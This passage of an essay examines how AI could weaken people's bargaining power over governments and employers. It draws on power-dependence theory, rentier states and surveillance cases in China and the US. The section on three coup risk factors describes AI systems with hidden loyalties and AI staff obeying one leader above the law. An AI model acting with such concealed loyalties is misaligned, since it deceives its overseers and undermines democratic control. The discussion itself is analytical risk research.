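Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* that power belongs to a relationship rather than to a person, so calling someone powerful means little without saying over whom. The power of one party, A, over another, B, equals B's dependence on A. That dependence grows with how much B wants what A controls, and shrinks as B finds other ways to get it. B may also have power over A, since A may depend on B, and A's advantage is the difference between the two.

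A factory owner has a large advantage over any single worker, because the worker needs the wage and the owner can replace him within a week. If all the workers stop together, the owner has no one else to do the work. Emerson listed such coalitions among the ways an unequal relationship moves back towards balance, because they deny the stronger party its alternatives. AI that can do the work gives the owner an alternative again, one that workers cannot recruit into a union.

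Governments need people in more ways than factory owners do. They need officials to run the administration, soldiers and police to carry out orders, and taxpayers to pay without resisting. An official can refuse to sign an order, a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and taxpayers can demand a say in how the government spends their money. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on Charles Tilly's work on how states formed, argue that governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. They add that South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law under autocratic governments and became democracies about two generations later.

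The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson formalized this kind of bargain in a model that *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) restates. An elite decides how much to share with everyone else, who can accept the offer or revolt. The elite shares just enough that revolting isn't worthwhile. No revolution happens in the model, but the threat of one determines how much people get. Because this threat is temporary, people have little reason to believe a promise made while crowds fill the streets, which the elite can break once the crowds go home. To make its promise believable, the elite has to give people something harder to take back, such as the vote.

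There is some historical evidence for this. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* (Aidt, Leon and colleagues) found that credible threats of revolution led governments to reform pre-emptively in nineteenth-century Europe, in Africa around the end of the twentieth century, and in Britain, where the Great Reform Act of 1832 gave more men the vote. *Democratization under the threat of revolution* (Aidt and Franck) reports that political violence affected the 1831 election that made the Act possible. *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) studied how members of Parliament voted on reform in March 1831, and found that peaceful agitation and mass support also played an important role. Violent unrest in towns had some influence, and unrest in the countryside had none.

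### A simple model

A small calculation shows how automation could weaken this kind of bargaining. Suppose an institution produces output worth 100 a year. AI does a share *a* of the work and people do the rest. If people resist together, their part of the work stops and the AI's part continues. They succeed in coordinating with probability *p*. The institution's expected loss from resistance is then:

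(1 − *a*) × 100 × *p*

An institution that cares only about its output would give up this much to prevent resistance, and no more.

| Share of work done by AI (*a*) | Largest concession if *p* = 0.5 | Largest concession if *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

When *p* is 0.5, the largest concession worth making falls from 40 to 5 as AI's share of the work rises from 0.2 to 0.9. If *p* also drops to 0.2, perhaps because surveillance makes organising harder, the concession falls to 2.

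The model leaves out a lot. In particular, it assumes that AI can keep doing its share of the work when people stop doing theirs. If the last tenth of the work is keeping the power stations running, a strike stops everything and the expected loss returns to 50. So *a* should measure how much the institution could still produce if people walked out, which may be far less than the share of tasks that AI does.

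Output is also fixed at 100. If AI raised it to 1,000, the tenth that people produce would be worth 100, and the institution would concede up to 50. That is more than the 40 it would have conceded when AI did only a fifth of the work. People could be better off than before even though their share of the total fell from 40 percent to 5 percent.

In the model, people can resist only by stopping work. Real rebels can also seize or destroy what the machines produce, so even a fully automated institution might have to buy them off, though repressing them may cost less. The two variables probably also affect each other. People who have lost their jobs can't go on strike, but they have more time to protest and less to lose. The model also leaves out elections, courts and rulers with a conscience.

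### Exploitation and exclusion

An institution that no longer needs people's work may not exploit them at all, as Wright defines exploitation in *Class, Exploitation, and Economic Rents*. His definition is narrower than those of most of the philosophers. The exploiters must gain from the exploited being worse off, must do so by keeping them away from some productive resource, such as land or machinery, and must be able to appropriate their labour as a result. If people lose out through exclusion but nobody uses their labour, Wright calls it "nonexploitative economic oppression".

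He illustrates the difference with European settlers in South Africa and North America. Both groups took the land, and both conflicts were bitter. The settlers in South Africa then used the indigenous population as farm labourers and later as miners, while those in North America mostly had no use for indigenous labour. The North American settlers could resort to genocide because their prosperity did not depend on Native Americans staying alive, whereas a slave owner or mine owner loses money when his workers die.

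According to Wright, exploited people also have some power because they are "conscious agents, not robots" and control how hard they work. Getting effort out of them takes supervision and punishment, which cost money. An employer who can use robots instead avoids that cost and has no reason to make concessions in return for effort.

Partial automation could make exploitation worse before that happens, but not through *a* alone. In the model, when AI does half the work, people produce 50 and can win at most 25, which is still half of what they produce. Their position per unit of work gets worse only if *p* also falls. At *p* = 0.2, they would get 10 out of 50. One reason to expect such a fall is that displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, and another is that a firm with some AI capacity can sit out a strike for longer. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) adds that when algorithms set pay,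 hire people and monitor them individually, they break up collective bargaining positions faster than workers can organise a response.

Wages could still rise for a while. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labour's share of income is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve industrialised economies it examines, so technology that reduced the share would raise pay. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. So rising pay in the early years would not show that workers were safe.

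Full automation might replace exploitation with neglect. The four-premise argument uses "exploitation" more broadly than Wright does, to include taking unfair advantage of tenants, customers or people whose data an institution wants. But even in this broader sense, an institution can't exploit people who have nothing it wants. It might leave them alone, which would still be bad if they had no income. If they lived on land that somebody wanted for data centres or power plants, the North American precedent would be more relevant than neglect.

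### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole societies. People influence the economy and the state explicitly by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also influence both implicitly, because firms make what people want to buy, and people buy it with the wages firms pay them. Labour has received around 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never had to live without it.

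Institutions can stop needing people without anyone planning it. A firm that insists on human decisions loses business to faster competitors, and a government that relies on human soldiers and analysts worries about falling behind its rivals. When people expect machines to take over a skill, they stop investing in learning it, which makes them easier to replace. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain comfortable but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

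Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state would not solve this problem by taxing the profits from AI and paying everyone an income. People who lived on government payments would have no taxes to withhold, and the government would have economic power over them. For example, a basic income that helped a driver refuse Uber's terms would also make her dependent on the state.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this account every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In the past, people have interpreted new technologies, fought over them and changed their course. Jedlička expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to be enough to provoke major social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

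Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they say much more about why this would fail than about who would try it. If Jedlička is right about the timing, the conflict would begin while people still had most of their bargaining power. In the model, people could win concessions of up to 40 if they acted when AI did a fifth of the work, but only 5 if they waited until it did nine-tenths. They would then have to make those concessions last, a problem that Acemoglu and Robinson identified.

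### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already live mostly on money that their citizens did not earn. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of online essays, argues that governments and companies living on income from AI would likewise have little financial reason to pay for schools, hospitals or anything else that makes people productive.

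Drago and Laine also suggest checking whether this is happening by tracking how much government revenue comes from taxes on AI companies and their biggest customers. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If the share from AI companies and their biggest customers grew to roughly what oil provides in those two countries, the incentives would have changed.

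Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. No country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute the connection. In data going back to 1800, they found no sign that oil held democracy back, and they think earlier studies mistook cause for effect. Andersen and Ross maintain that Haber and Menaldo's own analysis contains evidence of a curse. Ross points out that badly governed countries attract less exploration, which should make the curse look smaller than it is. The effect on autocracies seems to have emerged only after the 1970s, so an average over two centuries could easily hide it.

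It is much less obvious that oil damages countries that are already democracies. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* lists Norway, Canada and Denmark as stable democracies that produce a lot of oil, and reports that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, it would help dictators stay in office but would not necessarily end democracies.

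Dictators with similar oil incomes also treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was 263 per thousand in 1971 and still 109 in 2010. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2024) attributes such differences to the threats that rulers face. Oman's rulers confronted subversive movements in the 1960s and 1970s and used welfare to win people over. In its global data, the paper found this effect only in oil-rich countries, and only for movements that sought to take over the central government.

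A ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may still pay for their hospitals if they could overthrow him. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone from a government with advanced AI, which could spot an uprising early and perhaps defeat it with drones. They also note that a regime that has bought off its opponents can return to repression later.

Unlike oil, AI does not run out, so governments that rely on it would have less reason than oil states do to develop the rest of the economy. More importantly, oil money pays soldiers but does not replace them. Every oil state has needed people to obey its orders, so these cases show what happens when a government stops needing taxpayers, but not what happens when it stops needing soldiers as well.

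### Three risk factors for a coup

The need for soldiers is central to *AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. The paper notes that mature democracies rarely experience even attempted military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. It identifies three ways that AI surpassing the best human experts could remove this protection.

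**AI staff loyal to one leader.** An army or a ministry might replace its people with AI systems that put one person's orders above the law. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not expect this by default, since there would be pressure to make such systems obey the law. But a head of state often formally commands the armed forces, which provides a respectable reason to demand obedience. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when the authorities disagree about what is legal, and in a crisis people may not take the time to get this right.

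An AI system might have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while serving somebody else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. Existing examples of deceptive training are crude and easy to find. More advanced versions could be much harder to find, although auditors' methods would also improve.

A few executives or officials might be the only people able to use the most capable AI systems for strategy, persuasion or weapons research. If many groups had such systems, they could keep one another in check. Rising costs and government secrecy tend to reduce the number of groups with access, although open-weight models may narrow the gap between those groups and everyone else.

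These risks reinforce one another. For instance, someone with exclusive access to better AI than the auditors have could more easily keep a loyalty hidden. All three risks depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the report came out. The two kinds of loyalty matter most once governments and armies rely heavily on AI.

On Emerson's account, a leader who replaced his soldiers with machines would depend instead on whoever supplied and maintained them. A hidden loyalty in the machines would be an extreme form of that dependence. But a few suppliers are much easier to bribe, threaten or nationalise than a hundred thousand soldiers, and they have less reason to care about the public.

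Armies may automate anyway because they fear that their rivals will. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether an AI system in charge of dangerous weapons could ever have a soldier's freedom to disobey. If giving it that freedom would be too risky, perhaps nobody should build the system. The paper also suggests that each country might do best to insist that its *adversaries* keep humans in control of their weapons.

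### How much work AI has replaced

Most institutions still need people, and past automation has reduced that need slowly. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) cites evidence that labour's share of corporate income worldwide fell by about five percentage points between 1975 and 2012, and puts the usual rate of decline at 0.1 to 0.2 points a year. Even at 0.2 points a year, a share of 60 percent would take 300 years to disappear. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes recent evidence as mixed on whether job losses from AI are yet visible in economy-wide figures.

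Those rates mostly predate AI agents, so they are weak evidence of how fast AI could replace people. They are also the wrong measure for some purposes, because a ruler who wants to stop depending on people's obedience only has to automate enough of the police and the army, not farming or nursing. *AI-enabled coups* notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could stop other forces from intervening. But by the same reasoning, a few people in the right place could still stop an institution that had automated nearly everything else. As long as technicians have to repair the power lines and replace the chips, their refusal to work would do far more damage than their share of the wage bill suggests.

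### Rivals, votes and property

Competition between institutions can also protect people. Workers can leave a company that treats them badly for another, and a country that mistreats its scientists may lose them to its neighbours. But this helps people only while they have something the rival wants. A displaced clerk gains little from having ten possible employers if all ten prefer AI. Competition also speeds up automation, for the reasons Kulveit and colleagues give. It does more good among AI suppliers, because several independent companies are less likely than a single company to agree to serve one person's ambitions.

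*How to Count AIs* (2026) answers the worry about gradual disempowerment by pointing out that people would still have the vote and could use it to regulate AI. The vote doesn't depend on anyone's usefulness as a worker, and Norway's example suggests that democracy can outlast a government's need for income tax. But an election removes a president only if officials count the ballots honestly and the security forces stop obeying him when he loses. If AI systems loyal to him did those jobs, the vote would protect people much less. *Crisis without Collapse* makes a similar point about redistribution, which in its model lasts only as long as people keep up the political effort behind it.

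Property could protect people too. Someone who owned shares in AI companies would receive an income without working, and *Resolving the automation paradox* warns of danger to democratic governments unless workers own a significant part of the capital. It cites Norway, which invests its oil revenue in a public fund, as an encouraging example. Drago and Laine put the fund at more than $300,000 per citizen, but Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil. Ownership is a better defence against companies than against governments. A shareholder can sue a company that cheats her, but if the government takes her shares, she has to rely on its own courts and police to get them back.

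## Surveillance and the cost of resisting

A government can weaken its people's bargaining power by stopping them from acting together, even if it automates none of their work. In the bargaining model, the most an institution will concede is its expected loss from resistance, which depends partly on *p*, the probability that people coordinate. When AI does a fifth of the work (*a* = 0.2) and *p* is 0.5, that loss is 40. If surveillance cuts *p* to 0.1, the loss falls to 8. To achieve the same reduction through automation alone, the institution would have to raise AI's share of the work from 20 percent to 84 percent.

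A modest improvement in detection could cause such a fall. Suppose a strike needs ten organisers, and the police can prevent it by catching any one of them beforehand. If the police have a 7 percent chance of catching each organiser, independently of the others, all ten stay free about 48 percent of the time (0.93¹⁰). If that chance rises to 20 percent, all ten stay free only about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). Real movements are usually harder to stop than this, because they can replace organisers they lose, and some protests have almost no organisers. But people who think the police might identify them also have a reason to stay at home, so surveillance can lower *p* before the police catch anyone.

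### From records to arrests

Surveillance starts with the records that cameras, phones, bank cards and social media constantly produce, as they did long before the current generation of AI. Most of these records are useless to the police until they know whom each one concerns, so the next step is to link each person's records to a single identity. Facial-recognition software compares a face in a crowd with a file of identity photographs, and a number plate leads to the car's owner. An anonymous social media account can be just as easy to trace. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) says that logging in to a delivery service with the account once may be enough to connect it to a real name and perhaps a home address.

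Once the records belong to named people, software can search them for patterns, such as two phones that are often at the same address late at night. Language models extend this to speech and writing. They can search a million messages and pick out the ones about a march, even if nobody uses the word. Finally, somebody has to act on the result by questioning a person, refusing her a passport, arresting her or just telling her that the police know her plans.

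Surveillance used to be limited by a shortage of people to search through the data. A city with 10,000 cameras records 240,000 hours of video a day, and watching all of it in eight-hour shifts would take 30,000 people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, relied on this kind of labour. CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, pointed out that nobody has to pay software to read text messages or follow people's movements.

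Democracies ran into the same shortage. Ball worked on the *Guardian*'s reporting of the documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, which revealed how much data the US National Security Agency (NSA) was gathering. The agency had spent billions of dollars, but when it had to justify the program to Congress, it could only show that it had caught someone giving $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabab. It was collecting far more than it could analyse, and Ball thinks this is why many people stopped worrying about mass surveillance. London is full of cameras, but life there goes on much as before because hardly anyone looks at the footage.

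He argues that language models have removed the limit, and that how much governments watch people now depends only on policy and budgets. Some officials make similar claims about their own systems. According to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, Alexander Bastrykin, the head of Russia's Investigative Committee, announced that software now lets his investigators process terabytes of video quickly and has identified hundreds of suspects. His agency benefits from appearing to see everything, so his claim is weak evidence of how well the software works.

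Automated analysis could also make new kinds of law enforceable. In 2026 China introduced an ethnic unity law that forbids parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" that unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce a law so broad. This is a prediction about enforcement, and a government can also get considerable obedience from a law it enforces only occasionally.

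### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide the best measurement of how police AI affects protest. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. They then identified the contracts in which police and other security agencies bought facial-recognition AI. One, signed by a police department in Heilongjiang province in 2018, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

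Police bought more of this technology in the three months after local unrest, so a simple comparison would find the most AI in the most restless places and might suggest that AI causes protests. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which the police don't control. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder affect whether people in a particular place join in. The researchers tested whether weather that favoured unrest produced less of it in places where the police already had more AI.

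| What the authorities had more of | Change in the effect of weather on unrest |
|---|---|
| Police facial-recognition AI | A quarter smaller |
| Police facial-recognition AI together with high-resolution cameras | At least half smaller |
| High-resolution cameras alone | No suppression found |
| AI bought by bodies such as hospitals, schools and public banks | No clear change |

"More" here means more by one standard deviation, which measures how much places typically differ. The camera result fits the argument about analysts, because footage without software to search it did nothing to suppress unrest. The result for hospitals and schools makes it less likely that the places with more AI were simply better governed.

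The figure of a quarter is not very secure. Beraja and colleagues ran the calculation in four versions, and in two of them an effect that large would arise by chance more than one time in twenty. The result for AI and cameras together is firmer. Both results measure how strongly unrest responds to the weather, not the total amount of unrest. In average weather, places that had acquired more of both AI and cameras recorded more unrest, perhaps because unrest prompts the police to buy them.

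Taken at face value, these effects are much smaller than the fall in *p* from 0.5 to 0.1. Cutting *p* by a quarter would lower it to 0.375 and reduce the expected loss from 40 to 30. Cutting it by half would reduce the loss to 20. The comparison is rough, because the chance of a local protest on a stormy day is different from the chance that a national strike succeeds. The contracts also date from before police could use large language models. Later systems may suppress more unrest, but people have also had years to learn how to avoid them.

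Beraja and colleagues found that police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Buying AI can therefore make protest harder and reduce the state's need for police, which affects both numbers in the bargaining model.

The purchases also helped the companies that sold the technology. Two years after winning its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49 percent more software than it otherwise would have, including products for ordinary commercial customers. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which spending on repression pays for better AI and better AI strengthens the regime. This would entrench the regime by making it harder to remove. They don't believe China's stability has depended mainly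 on AI so far.

Better surveillance could also make repression harder to see from outside. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024), Beraja says autocracies might start to look less violent because they can discourage unrest before it happens. Anyone who measured repression by counting beatings and shootings would then conclude that it was declining.

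### Xinjiang

Mass surveillance in China goes furthest in Xinjiang, a north-western region that is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Police and officials there use a phone app connected to a central data system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and had a German security company reverse-engineer it. Its report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, shows each step from recording a person's data to arresting them.

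Officials collect details as small as the colour of a person's car and their height to the centimetre, and link them to the person's national identity number. The system also tracks phones, identity cards and vehicles, and monitors electricity and petrol station use. It flags people who use more electricity than normal, carry a phone registered to somebody else, or leave their home area without police permission. The app classes 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious, and prompts officers to investigate people whose relatives have a new phone number. An officer investigates each case, and some of the people flagged end up in "political education" camps, which by credible estimates held up to a million people.

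The investigators never logged in to the app or connected to its servers, so they could establish what the app tells officers to do, but not how often a flag led to detention. The Chinese government says its systems target terrorists precisely. Human Rights Watch replies that most of the behaviour on the list has no clear connection with terrorism, and the list supports this.

The camps and the monitoring are mainly persecution rather than exploitation, since holding hundreds of thousands of people costs the state money and takes them away from their jobs. The charge of exploitation concerns the state's labour-transfer programmes, under which officials move Uyghurs from villages to work in factories and on farms, sometimes in distant provinces. The Chinese government calls this poverty relief, but the United States considers it forced labour and since 2022 has barred goods made in Xinjiang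 unless the importer can prove they were made without it.

Surveillance makes refusal dangerous. If the police can detain a woman for using too much electricity, she would be unwise to turn down a job that an official has chosen for her. Employers gain her work, she is vulnerable because of what the state might do to her, and the threat makes the exchange unfair. She might well earn more than she did in her village, but that would not make the arrangement acceptable, any more than it did for the man in the pit.

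The app collects information, receives reports of suspicious activity and prompts investigations, but none of these functions assigns anyone to a factory. The connection between the data system and the labour transfers is therefore a reasonable inference from the fact that the same people are subject to both. In Mao's time, officials controlled people by keeping them where they were registered to live, which would ruin a modern economy. Human Rights Watch explains that the present system restricts people to different degrees, which allows the movement of labour that the economy needs. The authorities can therefore control a population and still use its labour.

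### Number plates and purchased data in the United States

American police have access to much similar information, though they have gathered it for other reasons. Flock, a private company, runs a network of roadside cameras that read number plates. One camera shows only that a car went past, but a network can show where the driver sleeps, worships and goes to meetings. *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon, 2026) warns that a system sold for reading plates can also track dissenters. Ball cites a documented case from the news site 404 Media in which police used Flock to follow a man across state lines and create a pretext for searching his car for cannabis.

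That case involved a suspected petty offence and no politics, but it shows how the technology makes minor suspicions worth pursuing. Detectives would not normally follow somebody between states over a little cannabis, because it would take several officers most of a day. When the search takes a few minutes at a desk, they can track almost anyone.

Government agencies also buy data from brokers, who combine and sell the information that apps and shops collect about their customers. An agency doesn't have to compel a company to hand over data it can buy. *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (Cohn and Schneier, 2026), by two long-standing critics of government surveillance, argues that the methods the United States adopted after the attacks of September 2001 have spread well beyond national security. Ordinary law enforcement now uses them routinely, and so does Immigration and Customs Enforcement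 (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations.

Ball imagines all of this being used together against a protest. Residents of an American city organise against ICE raids. Federal agencies use purchased data to match anonymous accounts to names, and AI-run accounts join the private chat groups after months of posing as locals. By the time people reach the street, the police already know who they are and can arrest them as they cross a line. The scenario is hypothetical, but Ball says that all the technology for it exists and is already widely used. It is still hard to combine the parts into a system that works under pressure across agencies with different databases and rules, and governments are often bad at this. The philosopher Seth Lazar, whom Ball interviewed, thinks that only official incompetence currently protects people's liberties.

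It is hard to tell how much surveillance already discourages protest in the United States. *Chilling Effects of Trump's War on Free Speech Extend Far Beyond Campus Walls* (Schneier and Penney, 2026) describes universities where student activism has almost disappeared, even though the president is unpopular with young people. The decline followed lawsuits, arrests, deportations and expulsions. A student who saw a classmate deported would have a reason to keep quiet even without cameras on campus, although better identification makes the threat apply to more people.

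*AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026), another essay by the same two writers, predicts systems that detect every case of littering or jaywalking and fine the person at once. The writers think this would hold back social progress, which is plausible because many reforms began with people breaking a law that most of their neighbours still supported. But such systems do not exist yet, and voters who dislike speed cameras might dislike these even more.

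### Watching the officials

Individual officials can also check a government, sometimes as effectively as citizens acting together. During Donald Trump's first term, a career civil servant disclosed the attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine, and the disclosure led to Trump's impeachment, according to Lawfare. Other officials resist more quietly, by losing a file or taking six months over a task that needs two weeks.

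Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that this kind of resistance depends on politicians not knowing everything their officials do or think. Governments hold many records on their staff, but these used to sit in separate systems. AI can combine them. If a document leaks, for example, software might compare the list of people who opened it with their phone records, movements and past complaints, and identify a few likely suspects within hours. A leader who wants loyal staff could search for doubters the same way before they leak anything.

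Officials protect democracy when they delay an unlawful order, but they can also undermine it by delaying a lawful policy because they voted for the other party. A minister may be able to tell the difference only by monitoring what they do. Some monitoring also exposes corruption. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Nagawa wants governments to update the laws that protect officials' independence to cover what AI can now do with staff records, but does not ask them to stop keeping those records.

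Officials can also resist surveillance, as they did with Zero Trust. Local governments began to abandon the system in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, who had leverage because the state needed them to run things. Officials in Xinjiang seem to have had less success. The police app they use for surveillance also monitors them, scoring how well they complete their tasks.

A ruler could avoid the problem by having fewer officials. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at a Russian state television channel, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign telling viewers not to believe propaganda. In *The AI Autocrat* (2026), Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier report that a growing number of presenters on RT, another Russian state network, are computer-generated. Margarita Simonyan, who runs RT, has pointed out that such presenters won't get arrested.

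Reading the news is a fairly easy job to automate. Gunitsky also reports that a Russian minister has said AI could replace half the country's officials, and that the United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents run half of its federal government operations within two years. Neither government has yet shown that it can manage without the people who now do this work. It is also hard to measure how much the monitoring of officials has already achieved, because there is no record of the leaks it prevents.

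### Errors, missing information and disobedience

Authoritarian governments have difficulties with AI that better software may not solve. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls one of these the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A system that predicts who will cause trouble gives each person a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as dangerous. If the threshold is low, the police catch more of the government's real opponents but also harass many harmless people, who may then turn against the government. A high threshold spares harmless people but misses more real opponents.

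The numbers are awkward because real opponents are rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a region of ten million are planning a protest, and the police can choose between two settings:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers flagged | 900 | 500 |
| Other people flagged | about 100,000 | about 10,000 |
| Flagged people who are organisers | 0.9% | 4.8% |

These figures are invented, but they favor the software. The low setting wrongly flags only 1 percent of harmless people, and the high setting only 0.1 percent. Even so, at least 95 percent of the people the police visit have done nothing.

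Better data would reduce the errors, and Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that the dilemma is permanent may be too strong for some uses of AI. Recognising a known activist at a railway station is much easier than predicting who will become one. The dilemma also matters to a government only to the extent that harassing innocent people harms the government itself. In Xinjiang, official documents say that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken", and the authorities seem to have accepted an enormous number of errors. They could do so because most of the victims belonged to a minority whose anger did not threaten the government. A regime that treated its main supporters this way would run a greater risk.

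Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's policy on COVID-19. For nearly three years local officials enforced strict lockdowns, partly because their superiors judged them on keeping order. In November 2022 protests broke out across the country. People held up blank sheets of paper, which the police found difficult to punish as forbidden speech. On 7 December the government lifted most of the controls. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "threshold whiplash", a cycle in which officials tighten controls until people revolt and then suddenly relax them.

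The episode is good evidence that heavy surveillance does not prevent protest. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* notes that the anger had been building for months despite extensive censorship, and that disputes over land, unpaid wages and pollution still lead to protests in China. The episode is weaker evidence for the calibration dilemma, because the lockdowns confined whole cities whether or not an algorithm had flagged anyone, and the economy was also in trouble.

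Repression can also spoil the data that AI learns from. People who fear the government hide their opinions, so software trained on their messages learns little about what they think. *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, summarizes an experiment on Chinese censorship that tested this. The AI censored less accurately where past censorship and repression had been greater, and it lost more accuracy in a crisis, when people suddenly said what they meant. More data did not easily fix the problem. This should affect software that judges opinions more than software that records movements, since a frightened person can hide her views but still has to travel to a meeting.

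People also adapt by wearing masks, using code words and moving to private chats. Feldstein (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, adds that activists can also use AI to organise and expose corruption. But much of the deterrent effect of surveillance comes from what people believe about it. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. People who assume that the state sees everything behave as if it did, like the Uber driver who feared a penalty that may not exist. Telling people how often the systems fail could therefore raise *p*, provided the information is true and people believe it.

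Even a government that could identify all its opponents would have to arrest them. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that regimes still rely on people to carry out coercion, and that those people can shirk, defect or disobey. China keeps a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local party workers and small police stations for this purpose. Robots now do some of this work. Lawfare describes Chinese police robots that patrol public places, recognise wanted people and follow them until officers arrive, and others that can knock a suspect over or fire a net. For now, the patrol robots save officers' time without replacing them.

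The surveillance systems also need staff. Gunitsky thinks that a dictator who automates his officials' work will come to depend on the few engineers who maintain the machines, whose work he can't judge. The engineers could delay a warning or hide a name, and he might never find out. Russia has already tried to keep technology workers from leaving by exempting their firms from taxes and giving the workers cheap mortgages and exemptions from military service. The public might gain little from this dependence, since the engineers could sell their help to a rival who is no better.

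Most autocracies also have to get their most advanced AI from abroad. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most capable models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the end of the month. A police force that relied on those models would have lost access to them. A government can avoid this risk by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but it would still need engineers it could trust.

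## What democratic oversight requires and how it fails

A government that watches its people closely can still be under their control, provided they can find out what it does and stop it. According to the oversight premise, they can't. The premise is easier to test in parts, because an institution may meet some of the requirements of oversight and fail others. A use of power is under democratic oversight when it meets five conditions:

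1. Authorised: a law permits it, or someone whom voters can remove has approved it.
2. Known: the public, or a body acting for the public, can learn that it is happening.
3. Open to challenge: the people it affects can dispute it before someone independent.
4. Punishable: officials or executives who break the rules face a penalty.
5. Possible to end: voters, legislators or judges can stop it, and the institution obeys them.

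The later conditions depend on the second, since nobody can challenge or end something they have never heard of. But an institution can carry on for years after everyone knows what it is doing.

### How AI can defeat each condition

AI can extend a legal power beyond what the legislature intended. A law that lets an agency keep everyone's travel records permits much more once software can read them all, even though nobody has voted for the change. Privacy International, a London group that campaigns against surveillance, argues in its *Response to the inquiry of the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2025) that British governments have missed chances for nearly a decade to create a legal basis for AI tools while continuing to deploy them.

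Private ownership also weakens authorisation. The company that develops a model decides what the model will refuse to do and which opinions it will treat as legitimate. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that a government that buys the model also gets those decisions. A ministry can often adjust them, but one without the right staff will probably keep whatever the company chose. Some developers also forbid governments to use their models for certain purposes, which restrains the government without giving voters any say.

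A government can avoid oversight by keeping its use of power secret, and when it uses AI, the supplier often has secrets too. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who notes that when a government buys software to watch its citizens, trade-secret law protects the seller's methods and the government is reluctant to publish how it uses them.

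The opacity of AI systems makes their decisions harder to challenge. If an official refuses someone a benefit, a lawyer can question the official under oath and compare the answers with the file. Officials hide their motives too, but courts have had centuries of practice at uncovering them. A language model can also give a reason, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite evidence that the reasoning a model displays may not be what produced its answer, and nobody has a reliable way to cross-examine a model.

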